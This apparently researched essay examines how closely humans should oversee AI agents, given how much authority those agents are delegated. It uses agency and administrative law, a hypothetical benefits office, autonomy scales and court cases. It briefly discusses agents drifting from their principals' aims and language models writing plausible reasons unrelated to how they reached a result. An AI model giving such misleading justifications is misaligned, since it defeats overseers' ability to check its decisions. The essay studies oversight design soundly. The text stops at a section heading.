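# Matching Human Oversight to the Authority Delegated to AI Agents

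## What it means to delegate authority and keep oversight

In delegation, one person or body, the principal, gives another, the delegate, authority to decide or act on the principal's behalf. Companies, armies and governments depend on it. Until recently every delegate was a person or a group of people, but organisations now also delegate to AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, accounts or official systems. An AI agent can order stock, answer a complaint or decide a claim, and whoever deploys it has to work out how much human oversight it needs.

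People have faced that question about human delegates for centuries, and many of their answers are in two bodies of law. Agency law governs how one person acts for another, mostly in private dealings. Administrative law governs how legislatures, ministers and public agencies use public power and pass it on. The two disagree in places, and both were written with people in mind.

### A restaurant owner and a minister

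Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, describes agency as a relationship, formed by mutual consent, in which one person or entity agrees to act on behalf of another and under the other's control. Lawyers call the one who acts the "agent", so "delegate" is the safer word where "agent" could mean either that party or a piece of software.

Suppose a restaurant owner hires a manager and tells him to buy the food, spending up to £2,000 an order. Her manager now has actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, this means he may do what he reasonably believes she wants, based on what she has conveyed to him. That probably includes things she never mentioned, such as paying for delivery. He also has discretion, which is room to choose between outcomes the rules leave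 open, such as whether to buy cod or hake.

The owner can still buy fish herself after delegating that power to the manager. She can also instruct him, and he has a duty to follow lawful instructions. She can ask to approve an order before he places it, go through the invoices on Friday, or cancel an order if the supplier allows it. She can revoke his authority, even if she once agreed not to, and the revocation takes effect when he has notice of it. These powers make up her retained control. Subdelegation is when a delegate passes on some of his authority, and the manager may do this only if the authority she gave him allows it. If he appoints the sous-chef to buy in his place, he answers to her for what the sous-chef does.

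She also stays answerable to outsiders. If the manager places a £3,000 order, she may have to pay for it if something she said or did led the supplier reasonably to believe he could spend that much. This is called apparent authority, and it can outlast his actual authority. A supplier who has not heard that the manager was dismissed may still be able to hold her to his orders. She can also be liable if he carelessly injures someone in the course of the job.

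Administrative law starts from a stricter rule. When parliament gives an official a power, that official must by default use it personally. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022) explains that statutes most often relax this rule by expressly allowing delegation. In Australian federal law, a person who delegates a statutory power cannot direct how the delegate uses the discretion, or attach conditions to it, unless a statute allows this. The delegate signs in their own name. The delegator can issue non-binding guidelines, continue to use the power, and revoke the delegation.

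A second route is named after the English case *Carltona*, which concerned a minister's power to take possession of land. An official acts as the minister's "alter ego", and the law treats the official's decision as the minister's own. The court accepted this partly because the minister still answers to parliament for what the official does, and partly because no minister could exercise so many powers alone. An office that deploys software will want to direct it, so the restaurant manager and the *Carltona* official look like closer models than the independent statutory delegate. Whether software can legally hold either position is a separate problem.

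### An invented benefits office

In this hypothetical example, whose figures are all invented, an office pays a state benefit that claimants must renew. Officers currently decide the renewals. The office is considering an AI agent that would read each form, check it against official records, decide the claim, and then release the money or send a letter refusing or reducing the benefit.

The agent would handle 10,000 renewal claims a month. Of these, 8,500 end in payment and 1,500 in refusal or reduction. An officer needs 15 minutes to review a decision properly, which costs the office £8. Reviewing every decision would take 2,500 hours and cost £80,000 a month. Reviewing only the refusals and reductions would take 375 hours and cost £12,000.

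As the principal, the office would keep the power to instruct the agent, approve or reverse its decisions, and switch it off. Those powers are of little use unless somebody looks at what the agent does.

### Four kinds of oversight

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes three types of oversight: synchronous, where a person watches in real time and can step in; asynchronous, where a person reviews logs periodically; and anticipatory, where a person shapes what the system may do before it runs. For the benefits office, it is useful to sort oversight by when an officer sees a decision and how many decisions the officer sees, which gives four kinds: prior approval, live monitoring, full retrospective review and sampling.

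Under prior approval, no decision takes effect until an officer agrees, so an officer who notices that a refusal is wrong can stop it before it reaches the claimant. This matters most for acts that nobody can undo, which *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues should be confirmed beforehand. Prior approval adds labour and delay. The same paper proposes limiting the delay by having the controlling software trace which of the agent's planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval and carry on with the rest. Each approval still takes 15 minutes.

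Live monitoring means that a human watches the agent work and can stop it. Ten thousand claims a month is about one a minute during office hours, too many for a single officer to check each decision as it is made. The officer can still notice a large problem, such as refusals doubling since lunch. Stopping the agent then prevents further bad decisions, but letters already sent can't be taken back. Live monitoring prevents nothing if the agent runs overnight while nobody is watching.

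Reviewing every decision afterwards costs the same £80,000 as approving every one beforehand, but no claimant waits for an officer. With equal care, it should find the same errors, only later. How much the delay matters depends on what harm the error has done by then. The office can send a missing payment a fortnight late, but that won't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

With sampling, officers examine only some of the decisions after they take effect, which is a decent way to learn that the agent has a problem but a very poor way to protect a particular claimant. Suppose officers check one in 20 decisions, chosen at random, at a cost of £4,000 a month, and the agent has wrongly refused 60 people. Each of those people has a 5% chance that an officer will see their case. On average, officers find three of the errors and the other 57 stand. The chance that the sample includes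 at least one of the 60 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

All four kinds produce records, and the office can easily misread them. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) models a delegation as a principal, an agent, a set of permitted tasks and a corrector who reviews some of the output. It measures the agent's success rate before correction separately from the quality of the whole system's output. If the agent gets 94% of claims right and officers' corrections raise that to 99%, a manager who sees only the 99% might decide that the officers are no longer needed. Without them, accuracy would fall to 94%.

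Reviewing an agent's decisions one at a time can also miss some harms. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a sensible reason, but over a week most of them fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the head of the group cares about supervising students. Approving each refusal might never have exposed this pattern, and it would have defeated the purpose of having a secretary. Reviewing the refusals together would expose it, but only after the students had lost their meetings. The paper concludes that, before the agent starts, the principal has to set out purposes, limits and triggers for calling in a human, and then revise them as the agent's record comes in. It presents this as an addition to other forms of oversight, which seems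 right because a written limit protects nobody if the agent ignores it and no one checks.

Some evidence suggests that people who work with agents arrive at this mixture on their own. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents. The developers set controls before giving the agent a task, planned jointly with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. But these were heavy users with good resources, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other groups to find oversight harder. A benefits officer checking a refusal letter, for example, has no tool as convenient as a test suite.

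Public auditors also lean towards prevention. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets the rules for federal managers, now emphasises preventive controls and asks managers to consider the risk of improper payments.

### More authority, more oversight, less time

The natural proposal is that the principal should watch a delegate more closely the more it can decide, spend or take away. European law already contains a version of this. *Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires oversight of high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person, is only one factor, since an agent can work unaided all day on tasks that bind nobody.

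Principals delegate because they lack the time or expertise to decide for themselves, and the same shortage limits how well they can check the decisions made for them. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes delegation as a trade of control for expertise, in which responsibility shifts but does not disappear. Courts have accepted that delegation is necessary. In the 1989 opinion excerpted in Teaching American History's *Mistretta v. United States*, the US Supreme Court held that Congress "simply cannot do its job" without delegating, because its problems have become so complex and technical. Australia's High Court reasoned similarly about a tax commissioner who could not deal personally with millions of assessments, although the Australian Government Solicitor notes that a power with drastic consequences for an individual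 may still need its holder's personal attention.

Economists have a model of what happens next. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model a boss learns enough to judge the available projects with probability E. If she does, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If she does not, but her subordinate is informed (probability e), she accepts the subordinate's favourite. That is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. Her expected gain is

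EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is what it costs her to become informed. Put in E = 0.1 and e = 0.9. She makes a decision of her own 10 times in 100 and rubber-stamps the subordinate's choice 81 times. In the remaining nine cases neither of them knows enough and nothing happens. She could overrule the subordinate at any point, so her formal authority is complete. Nor is she being lazy, because an uninformed boss who overrules a proposal risks picking something worse.

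The benefits office could end up in the same position. If it requires officers to approve all 10,000 decisions but pays for only 250 hours of their time, each decision gets a minute and a half. The officers then formally approve every decision in advance, but the agent has most of the real authority. Lack of time is only one of the human limits on overseers.

Part of the model doesn't fit software well. Aghion and Tirole assume a subordinate who has his own interests and works harder when the boss is less likely to overrule him. Baum and colleagues reject that picture for AI agents and write instead of misalignment and drift, meaning dispositions that depart from what the principal set out. The model's point about information still applies, because a principal who cannot judge a proposal will tend to approve it, whatever produced it.

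### Caputo's case for administrative law

If overseers usually know less than their delegates, a body of law built around that gap should be useful. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) argues that administrative law fits this description. Legislatures create expert agencies and courts review them, though both know less than the agencies do. Agencies can also drift from their public purpose because of industry capture or internal pressures. Caputo asks whether AI systems should help govern AI, for instance by proposing the thresholds at which a company must test a model for danger. A benefits office is a more ordinary case, but it has the same problems of unequal knowledge and drift, so Caputo's five lessons can be tried on it.

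The balance between empowering a delegate and controlling it can be adjusted. If courts and legislatures interfere too much with an agency, they lose the benefit of its expertise, and if they interfere too little, the agency pursues its own aims. Caputo's example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer, on the view that deference had given agencies too much autonomy.

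Caputo also holds that delegation should be specific and limited. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be very explicit when it delegates major questions. Some matters may be best not delegated at all. For the office, "process renewals efficiently" would be a poor grant of authority, because it leaves the agent to decide when a missing payslip justifies stopping someone's payments.

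The most useful lesson for a busy overseer is to check procedure. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency's technical decision was correct can still check that the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. Those reasons must be the agency's real ones, not justifications made up afterwards. Similarly, without deciding the claim again, an officer can check whether the agent read the payslip it cites. But a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached the result. Caputo hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and monitoring of a model's written reasoning could eventually give a fuller guarantee than human agencies offer. The paper contains no experiments to support this hope, and the usefulness of reason-giving for AI agents depends heavily on it.

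Public participation is the fourth lesson. US agencies must give notice of new rules and take comments, and people whose cases they decide have procedural rights. Caputo values participation for legitimacy and because affected people know things that officials do not. Claimants would probably report sooner than any reviewer that the agent misreads payslips from people with two jobs.

Finally, relying on someone else's competence is often sensible. Congress would have to rebuild itself to do all the work its agencies do, and that would make it a worse legislature. An office that redid every renewal by hand would similarly gain little from the agent.

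Caputo acknowledges that the analysis is preliminary, that both fields are changing quickly, and that the Supreme Court is reconsidering basic parts of administrative law while others try to borrow from it. Caputo also concedes that in many areas the doctrine does not fit the problems AI raises. The paper does not offer decision rules for when an organisation should delegate, and leaves those to further work.

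## How to measure the authority an AI agent holds

Before the benefits office can decide how closely to watch its agent, it has to work out how much authority it would be giving the agent. An agent can be very capable and run for a long time by itself but still have no authority at all. People tend to answer with such facts about the software, which are worth knowing but don't measure authority.

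Capability is what the agent can do well. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) cites one popular measure of it, the time a person would need to do software tasks that the leading models can complete about half the time. That time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours by February 2026. The agent may take far less time than a person, so the measure does not show how long it can work unsupervised.

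Autonomy is how long and how far an agent works without a human. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as something developers choose. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. In one of the paper's examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run in the background all day, doing huge numbers of sums unsupervised. It is highly autonomous even though it can do very little. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback is less autonomous, though it can do much more.

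An agent's authority is what its actions change for other people. Suppose the calculator agent adds up claimants' weekly income. It has almost no authority if an officer glances at the total while reading the file, but a lot if the payment system uses the total to stop payments to anyone over the limit. The software is the same in both cases and only the use of its output differs, so testing the agent can't show how much authority it has.

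Old and simple software can therefore hold authority too. Mills points out that when a lender adds AI to a loan assessment that was already automatic, the human's role stays the same. The simple formula that the AI replaced may have been rejecting applicants for years.

The office estimates harm from both the agent's capability, which determines how often it makes a mistake, and its authority, which determines what each mistake does and to whom.

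### The components of authority

Authority has seven components that the office can check one at a time: final say, discretion, the size of the effect, reversibility, the people affected, the number of decisions and the power to subdelegate.

An agent has the final say if its decision takes effect unless somebody steps in, and it only advises if nothing happens until somebody acts. For example, if refusals go out automatically after two days unless an officer objects, the agent has the final say on every refusal that no officer opens. Authority can also vary within one system, since an agent might release payments itself but only recommend refusals. Even advice can have legal weight. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's top court treated producing a credit score as itself an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on the score.

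Discretion depends on how much the rules leave open. "Refuse if savings exceed the limit" leaves an agent almost none once it has the right figure, while "refuse if the claimant had no good reason for returning the form late" leaves a great deal. Discretion is different from freedom over the method. Mills describes genuinely agentic systems as ones that decide how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a human, but an agent could have all that freedom and still face a rule with only one correct result. The two aren't fully separate, because an agent that chooses which records to check can affect what it finds. An agent with little discretion can still have considerable authority, since it can stop someone's income by mechanically applying a savings limit.

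The office should judge the size of an effect from the claimant's side as well as its own. A £300 error that is negligible to the office may be a month's food for a claimant. An effect can also be non-financial. For instance, a finding that someone gave false information could count against them in later claims.

Even where the rules allow corrections, a decision is reversible only if somebody notices the error, knows how to challenge it and gets it corrected before it does further damage. A claimant who loses a payment will notice quickly but may not know how to appeal. One who receives too much may not notice until the office asks for the money back, after it has been spent. Mills raises a similar worry about agents that continuously manage people's finances, which may cause harm before the customer is aware of it.

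Who bears the effects of an agent's decisions also matters. In retail finance, customers may soon choose their own agents, set the limits and bear the results. An agent that handles benefits claims has authority over people who never agreed to it and cannot go to another provider. Some claimants, such as those with savings, can also absorb a mistake much better than others.

The number of decisions matters partly because an agent repeats its errors. An officer who works 150 hours a month and spends 15 minutes on each claim handles 600. If that officer misreads the payslips of people with two jobs, the mistake affects only such people among those 600, and a colleague may read the same payslips correctly. An agent that misreads these payslips will do so wherever they appear among all 10,000 claims. Very frequent decisions also weaken consent. Mills doubts that a customer who agrees once understands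 an agent that then makes thousands of micro-decisions.

The last component is whether the agent can pass work on. Feng and colleagues describe a chatbot that sends a person's medical question to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. Mills notes that developers increasingly combine agents so that several divide a task and check each other's work. If the benefits agent can hand payslips to a second agent, its authority includes whatever the second agent can do with them, and the office may not know the second agent exists.

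A profile that keeps the components separate is safer than a total score for working out what a particular agent can do to people. In a simple total, a low score on one component can cancel out a very high score on another. An agent that makes one decision a year could wrongly be rated average, even if that decision could close a hospital. A single grade is convenient for writing rules, though. Canada's federal government, for example, sorts automated decision systems into four impact levels.

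### Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five roles

The best-known alternatives to a profile are scales of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use are a later example. Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

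They illustrate it with one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model and its tools stay the same. When the user is an operator, they plan and carry out the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. For example, the agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.

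When the user is a consultant, the agent leads the work but asks the user which literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over the work directly. When the user is an approver, the agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off. The user can list those actions beforehand. When the user is an observer, the agent does everything. The user can read its activity logs but can control it only with an emergency off-switch.

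Feng and colleagues don't treat the higher levels as better. They think the operator role suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver role suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. They accept that the risks of agents that a human only observes may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

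They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run. A certificate would cover one set of tools in one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. To find the level, testers would set a pass mark and run the agent on a task with no human help. They would then add help in stages, starting with simple approvals and moving on to advice, until the agent passed. The least help it needed to pass would determine its level.

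This score would help the benefits office plan staffing, but it mixes autonomy with capability. An agent that never asked for help and often got claims wrong would miss the pass mark when working alone, so it would score below the observer level even if nobody in the office was checking it.

### How the Mills Review applies the scale to retail finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The Mills Review came out in July 2026, and the FCA has to decide whether to act on its recommendations. The review takes its five roles from Feng and colleagues and applies them to both customers and firms' staff.

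A customer acting as an operator might ask an AI tool to summarise a product's terms, while a collaborator might compare savings accounts with it. A consultant gives preferences to an agent that is building a plan for switching accounts. An approver signs off a transfer the agent has prepared, and an observer reads a log of what it did. Observers in the Review also set boundaries in advance and can step in when the system goes outside them, whereas observers in the original scale by Feng and colleagues have only an off-switch.

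Mills describes the consultant level, in the middle of the scale, in two ways. In one place the AI leads while the human gives guidance. Elsewhere, including in the table meant for firms, the AI recommends and the human decides. These descriptions grant the AI different authority, because a human who only gives guidance may not have the final say. The confusion may come from another scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists alongside Feng and colleagues' scale. In that scale the consultant is the AI, not the human, and it plays a substantial part only when a human calls on it.

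A survey for the Review asked 5,026 UK adults about a simplified version with three levels. Thirty-six per cent said they would definitely or probably use AI that looked at their accounts and made recommendations. Thirty per cent said the same of AI that also acted but asked permission each time, and 20% said so of AI that acted by itself on pre-set instructions or goals. The product was hypothetical, so these answers are weak evidence of what people would do with their pensions.

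Mills finds that most firms that use AI still keep their staff as operators or collaborators, although some programmers already act as consultants or approvers. Many firms could be much further along by 2030. Mills expects them to automate routine, easily reversed work from end to end, and to keep human approval, review or escalation for cases such as complex complaints and suspected fraud. Besides keeping a person "in the loop", a firm will have to specify what that person is there to do, what information they get, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how they pass a problem upwards.

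Mills concludes that the existing rules are sound but will come under strain as the human's role shrinks. One example is the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally answerable for parts of a firm's business. Mills expects it to work well while humans are operators, collaborators or consultants, but overseeing the process becomes harder when they are approvers. Once they are only observers, a firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control, even though it is still clear which executive is responsible.

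Mills recommends a lower ceiling for the regulator, saying the FCA should develop its own AI to the consultant and approver levels, "not Observer". (An earlier passage lists collaborator instead of consultant, but approver is still the highest level.) An agent might, for example, prepare a request for information from a firm for a human supervisor to approve. People would still make decisions on intervention and enforcement. This limit seems sensible because a regulator's decisions bind firms that had no choice about who made them. According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, the FCA plans to become an "agentic regulator" and automate more of its supervisory work.

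### What the scale leaves out

An agent that sorts a manager's email into folders and one that moves a customer's pension between funds can both be at the observer level, where each works alone within preset limits while a human occasionally looks at the log. If the email agent makes a mistake, the manager spends ten minutes looking for a message, but a mistake by the pension agent may leave the customer with less money in retirement.

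The objection is to using the level as a measure of authority. It doesn't quite apply to Feng and colleagues, who set out to describe the user's involvement and deliberately kept it separate from what the agent can do. The ARC framework uses the five levels more carefully, to describe autonomy within a wider risk classification.

Even within a level, the name of the human's role can leave out most of what matters about an agent's authority. An approver might sign off every payment or only supply passwords. Feng and colleagues argue that risks can also be similar across levels, since an agent that needs just one simple approval before it can start generating revenue has risks close to those of an agent that needs no approval.

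The scale also gives no role at any level to the claimant who loses the money. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever asks for the agent's services, which in the benefits office means an officer. A user can also be another AI agent, so an "approver" is not necessarily human. An office that relied on the label could believe a person had approved the agent's work when another program had.

The Mills Review contains evidence that some risks don't depend on the human's role. It predicts pressure on firms' operational resilience (their ability to keep services running) even when staff are only operators. If many firms rely on the same few AI providers, one failure can affect all of them, however closely their staff supervise the output.

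Regulators already look at what an agent does, whatever the human's role is called. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions at speed and scale. That concern covers who has the final say, how large the effects are and how many decisions are made.

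### When officers follow 98% of recommendations

Suppose the agent recommends paying or refusing each claim, but an officer makes every decision. Over a month, the officers follow 98% of the recommendations. The officers have all the formal authority, but the agent may have most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

But officers also follow good advice. If the agent is right 98% of the time and the officers check every claim carefully, they will agree with it 98% of the time.

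Suppose 200 out of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. Careful officers overrule exactly those 200, so every claim is decided correctly. In another office, officers read nothing and overrule 200 recommendations at random. On average, they catch four of the wrong ones and let the other 196 through. They also overrule 196 recommendations that were right, so 392 claims are decided incorrectly. The agreement rate is 98% in both offices, even though the careful officers followed none of the wrong recommendations and the careless ones followed 98% of them.

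The office needs to know how often officers follow the agent when it is wrong. Successful appeals give a rough idea, but they miss everyone who never appealed. A better method is to have experienced officers decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the agent's recommendations, then compare their decisions with those recommendations and the original decisions.

It can also measure how much the recommendation itself changes the outcome. Take one file and ask how likely an officer is to refuse it under each recommendation:

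influence = P(refuse, if the agent recommends refusal) − P(refuse, if the agent recommends payment)

A score of 1 means the agent is deciding, and 0 means its recommendation makes no difference. The careless officers score 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The careful ones score 0, at least on files where the evidence settles the answer. The office shouldn't run this test on live claims, since it would have to give officers wrong recommendations about real people's money. It could use closed files, showing half the officers one recommendation and half the other. Officers who know it is an exercise may take more care than usual, so the score would probably understate the agent's usual authority.

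A score above zero isn't bad in itself, because an adviser is useful only if it sometimes changes people's minds, and the agent may have spotted something the officer missed. The office should worry if the agent's influence stays just as strong when its reasons are poor.

Breaking down the 98% by type of recommendation also helps. Suppose all 200 overrulings were among the 1,500 recommendations to refuse or reduce a benefit. Officers would then have followed 87% of those and 100% of the 8,500 recommendations to pay. That pattern, which the overall rate doesn't show, would fit officers who contest refusals and leave payments to the agent.

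Records of how the officers work can support either reading. Approving long files in seconds, or never opening the documents behind a recommendation, would suggest rubber-stamping. The office should also check whether officers see the whole file or only the agent's summary, because an officer can think hard about a summary and still be swayed by what the agent left out. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for approvers but offer no test for it, so an office that adopts their scale would need to collect this evidence itself.

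### Two versions of the benefits agent

The office is considering two designs. In one, the agent only recommends an outcome to an officer. In the other, it decides the claim and carries out the decision itself. Both designs use the same model and records, so the agent is equally capable in each.

| Component | Agent that recommends | Agent that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Final say | Officer, on every claim | Agent, on every claim |
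| Discretion | Agent suggests how to read an open rule, and the officer can disagree | Agent settles whatever the rules leave open |
| Size of the effect | None until an officer acts | Up to the whole of a claimant's benefit |
| Reversibility | Officer can reject a mistake before it reaches anyone | A refusal stands until somebody notices and corrects it |
| People affected | Claimants, through the officer's decision | Claimants directly |
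| Number of decisions | 10,000 recommendations a month | 10,000 decisions a month, 1,500 of them against the claimant |
| Power to subdelegate | None, if it cannot call on other agents | None, if it cannot call on other agents |

On the five-role scale, the humans overseeing the agent that decides are observers. The agent that recommends is harder to place. Under Mills's table for firms, its officers are consultants, because the AI recommends and the human decides. Feng and colleagues would more likely call them approvers, since the agent does all the work and the human only signs off on it. The office can use either name without changing the agent's profile.

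The column for the agent that recommends describes formal authority, and it is accurate only if the officers actually decide. If the office paid for only a tenth of the hours the officers need, and a test on closed files then gave an influence score near 0.96, the office should treat the agent as one that decides, even though an officer signs every letter.

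## Which decisions may not be delegated

The benefits office may not be free to delegate authority to its agent, even when it knows how much authority the agent would hold. The office's own power to refuse a claim comes from a legislature, so the office is a delegate, and the law has long discouraged delegates from passing their work to someone else.

The traditional maxim is *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate". In the English case Catlin v Bell (1815), a woman gave a ship's master a shipment of millinery to sell for her in the West Indies. He could not sell it there, so he handed it to someone else to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed it. Although he had not caused the loss and may have been seeking a better market for her, the court ruled against him because she had placed "a special confidence" in him personally.

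The hats' owner had picked the shipmaster for his skill and honesty, and she knew nothing about the seller in Caracas. The maxim that a delegate may not delegate doesn't hold where that reason is absent. A delegate can pass work on if the principal allows it, if custom allows it, or if the task takes little judgement. The shipmaster could presumably have paid a porter to carry the hats ashore. In a benefits office, looking up a claimant's savings takes similarly little judgement, but deciding whether the claimant had a good reason for returning a form late is more like choosing where to sell the hats. An office that wants software to make that decision should first check whether its statute allows it.

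### What a legislature can hand over

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which may not delegate it. Congress can still leave discretion to the people who carry out its laws, as long as it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Under this test, which the Supreme Court adopted in 1928, the Court generally checks whether Congress has made clear the policy an agency must pursue and the limits of the agency's authority.

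In Whitman v American Trucking (2001), the Court stated that the discretion an agency may have depends on the scope of the power Congress gives it. Congress need provide very little guidance on how to define a "country elevator", a type of grain store, but it must provide more when the agency's action will affect the whole national economy. The statute in Whitman required an agency to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". That is little guidance for such a broad power, but the Court unanimously upheld the delegation (Oxford University Press). The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax". The Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both in 1935.

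Opponents of broad delegation hoped the U.S. Supreme Court would change its approach in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, to collect "sufficient" contributions from phone companies to support services for groups such as poor and rural customers. Congress set no maximum, and for early 2022 the FCC charged companies 25.2% of their projected revenue. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that these charges were taxes and that Congress must set a numerical limit on a tax.

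The Court disagreed by six votes to three. "Sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, because the FCC may not raise more than its programmes need. The statute also describes whom the programmes serve and what they can fund. Justice Kagan's majority opinion repeats Whitman's sliding scale but rejects the demand for a numerical limit. She points out that a law with a cap could still leave an agency free to do whatever it liked beneath it.

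Another part of the case is closer to the benefits office's problem. A private company estimates the revenues and costs behind the charge, and Consumers' Research complained that the FCC just rubber-stamped its figures. The Court replied that the figures can't take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that this is enough. It added that frequent agreement is hard to interpret, because the company may have discussed its figures with the FCC beforehand, or its task may have been too narrow to leave much to argue about. The same is true when officers follow 98% of an agent's recommendations. But the Court's test covers only formal authority, so an officer who approves a refusal in a minute and a half would pass it.

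The charge also becomes final if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after publishing it. The Court saw no problem with this, because the FCC had already reviewed the estimates and set the charge before the 14 days began. That reasoning wouldn't apply to an office that sends out its agent's refusals after two days unless someone objects, because the refusals could go out without anyone having looked at them.

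Under Justice Gorsuch's dissent, which two other justices joined, Congress would probably have to set a tax rate, or at least a cap. Stricter rules are attractive because voters can remove legislators but not the officials who write the details, and because a legislature that delegates in vague terms can take credit for the goal and let an agency take the blame for the cost. Some advocates argue from Catlin that voters chose their representatives much as the owner of the hats chose the shipmaster, so the representatives may not let anyone else make rules that bind citizens by force, however carefully they word the grant. On this view, agencies could still find facts, issue non-binding rules and choose what to enforce.

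The usual reply is that no government could work this way. Even Justice Scalia, who took the ban on delegation seriously, accepted that no statute can be entirely precise and that the people applying it must make some policy judgements. The remaining dispute is over how much judgement to leave to them. The stricter rule would also protect claimants less than it seems. It treats fact-finding as harmless, but if the law ends a claim whenever savings exceed a limit, whoever determines the savings figure decides the claim.

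Both sides argue about how much power a body receives. An office could satisfy either side without knowing whether a particular decision needs a human. Germany, France, the EU and California each have a test for deciding this.

### Germany's ban on automating discretion

Under § 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is an official's room to judge whether a vague phrase fits the facts. Ludwigs and Velling date the rule to 1 January 2017. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, lets regional broadcasters automate their fee notices, but only where there is no discretion.

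The test is meant to ensure that whoever has discretion judges each case individually. English law requires the same of human officials, who can follow a policy but must be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A program that applies a fixed rule doesn't meet this requirement, because the outcome is settled before the claimant says anything.

Language models weaken the argument that an automated system can't consider a claimant's circumstances. A model can read a letter explaining that the form was late because the claimant was in hospital, and treat her differently from someone who forgot. It may read the letter more carefully than a busy officer would. But somebody has to decide how much a hospital stay should count, and if the law left that decision to a public office, reading the letter well doesn't give a model the right to make it.

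In Austria, by contrast, the National Council voted on 23 September 2026 to allow fully automated decisions, and the upper chamber's consent is expected to be a formality, according to *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026). Until this change, a human had to approve every written decision, even those that machines produced in bulk, according to the bill's explanatory notes from Parlament Österreich. The new rule does not exclude discretionary decisions. The notes suggest, for example, that the administration could set out in advance how to exercise discretion. A ministry can select suitable types of case by regulation.

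Writing the choices down in advance works for common cases but not for claimants whose situations nobody foresaw. Austria gives claimants two weeks to object to an automated decision, without giving reasons. An objection cancels the decision, and a human must make the new one. The authority must also test the system before using it, keep checking it during use, and be able to intervene.

epicenter.works, a digital rights group, accepts full automation for low-risk mass procedures with clear rules, but complains that the reform takes too little account of how differently language models work. ÖRAK, the Austrian bar, insists that final responsibility must lie with a human, whereas the draft attributed decisions only to "the authority". That is an objection about accountability, and a more accurate system wouldn't meet it.

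A German benefits office would normally apply § 31a of Book X of the Social Code rather than § 35a. Under § 31a, which Fehmel quotes in slides on automated welfare decisions, an authority may fully automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also consider relevant facts the claimant provides. The wording does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. But someone has to pick out the cases that need an official, and an agent that does this already has considerable authority.

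Germany's federal government aimed to put a bill revising the Administrative Procedure Act to cabinet by the end of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026), so it is worth checking the current wording of § 35a, which may change. Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026) reports that the cabinet will let AI help to process asylum applications, but a human will still make the final decision, where a mistake can be irreversible.

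### France's ban on rules that revise themselves

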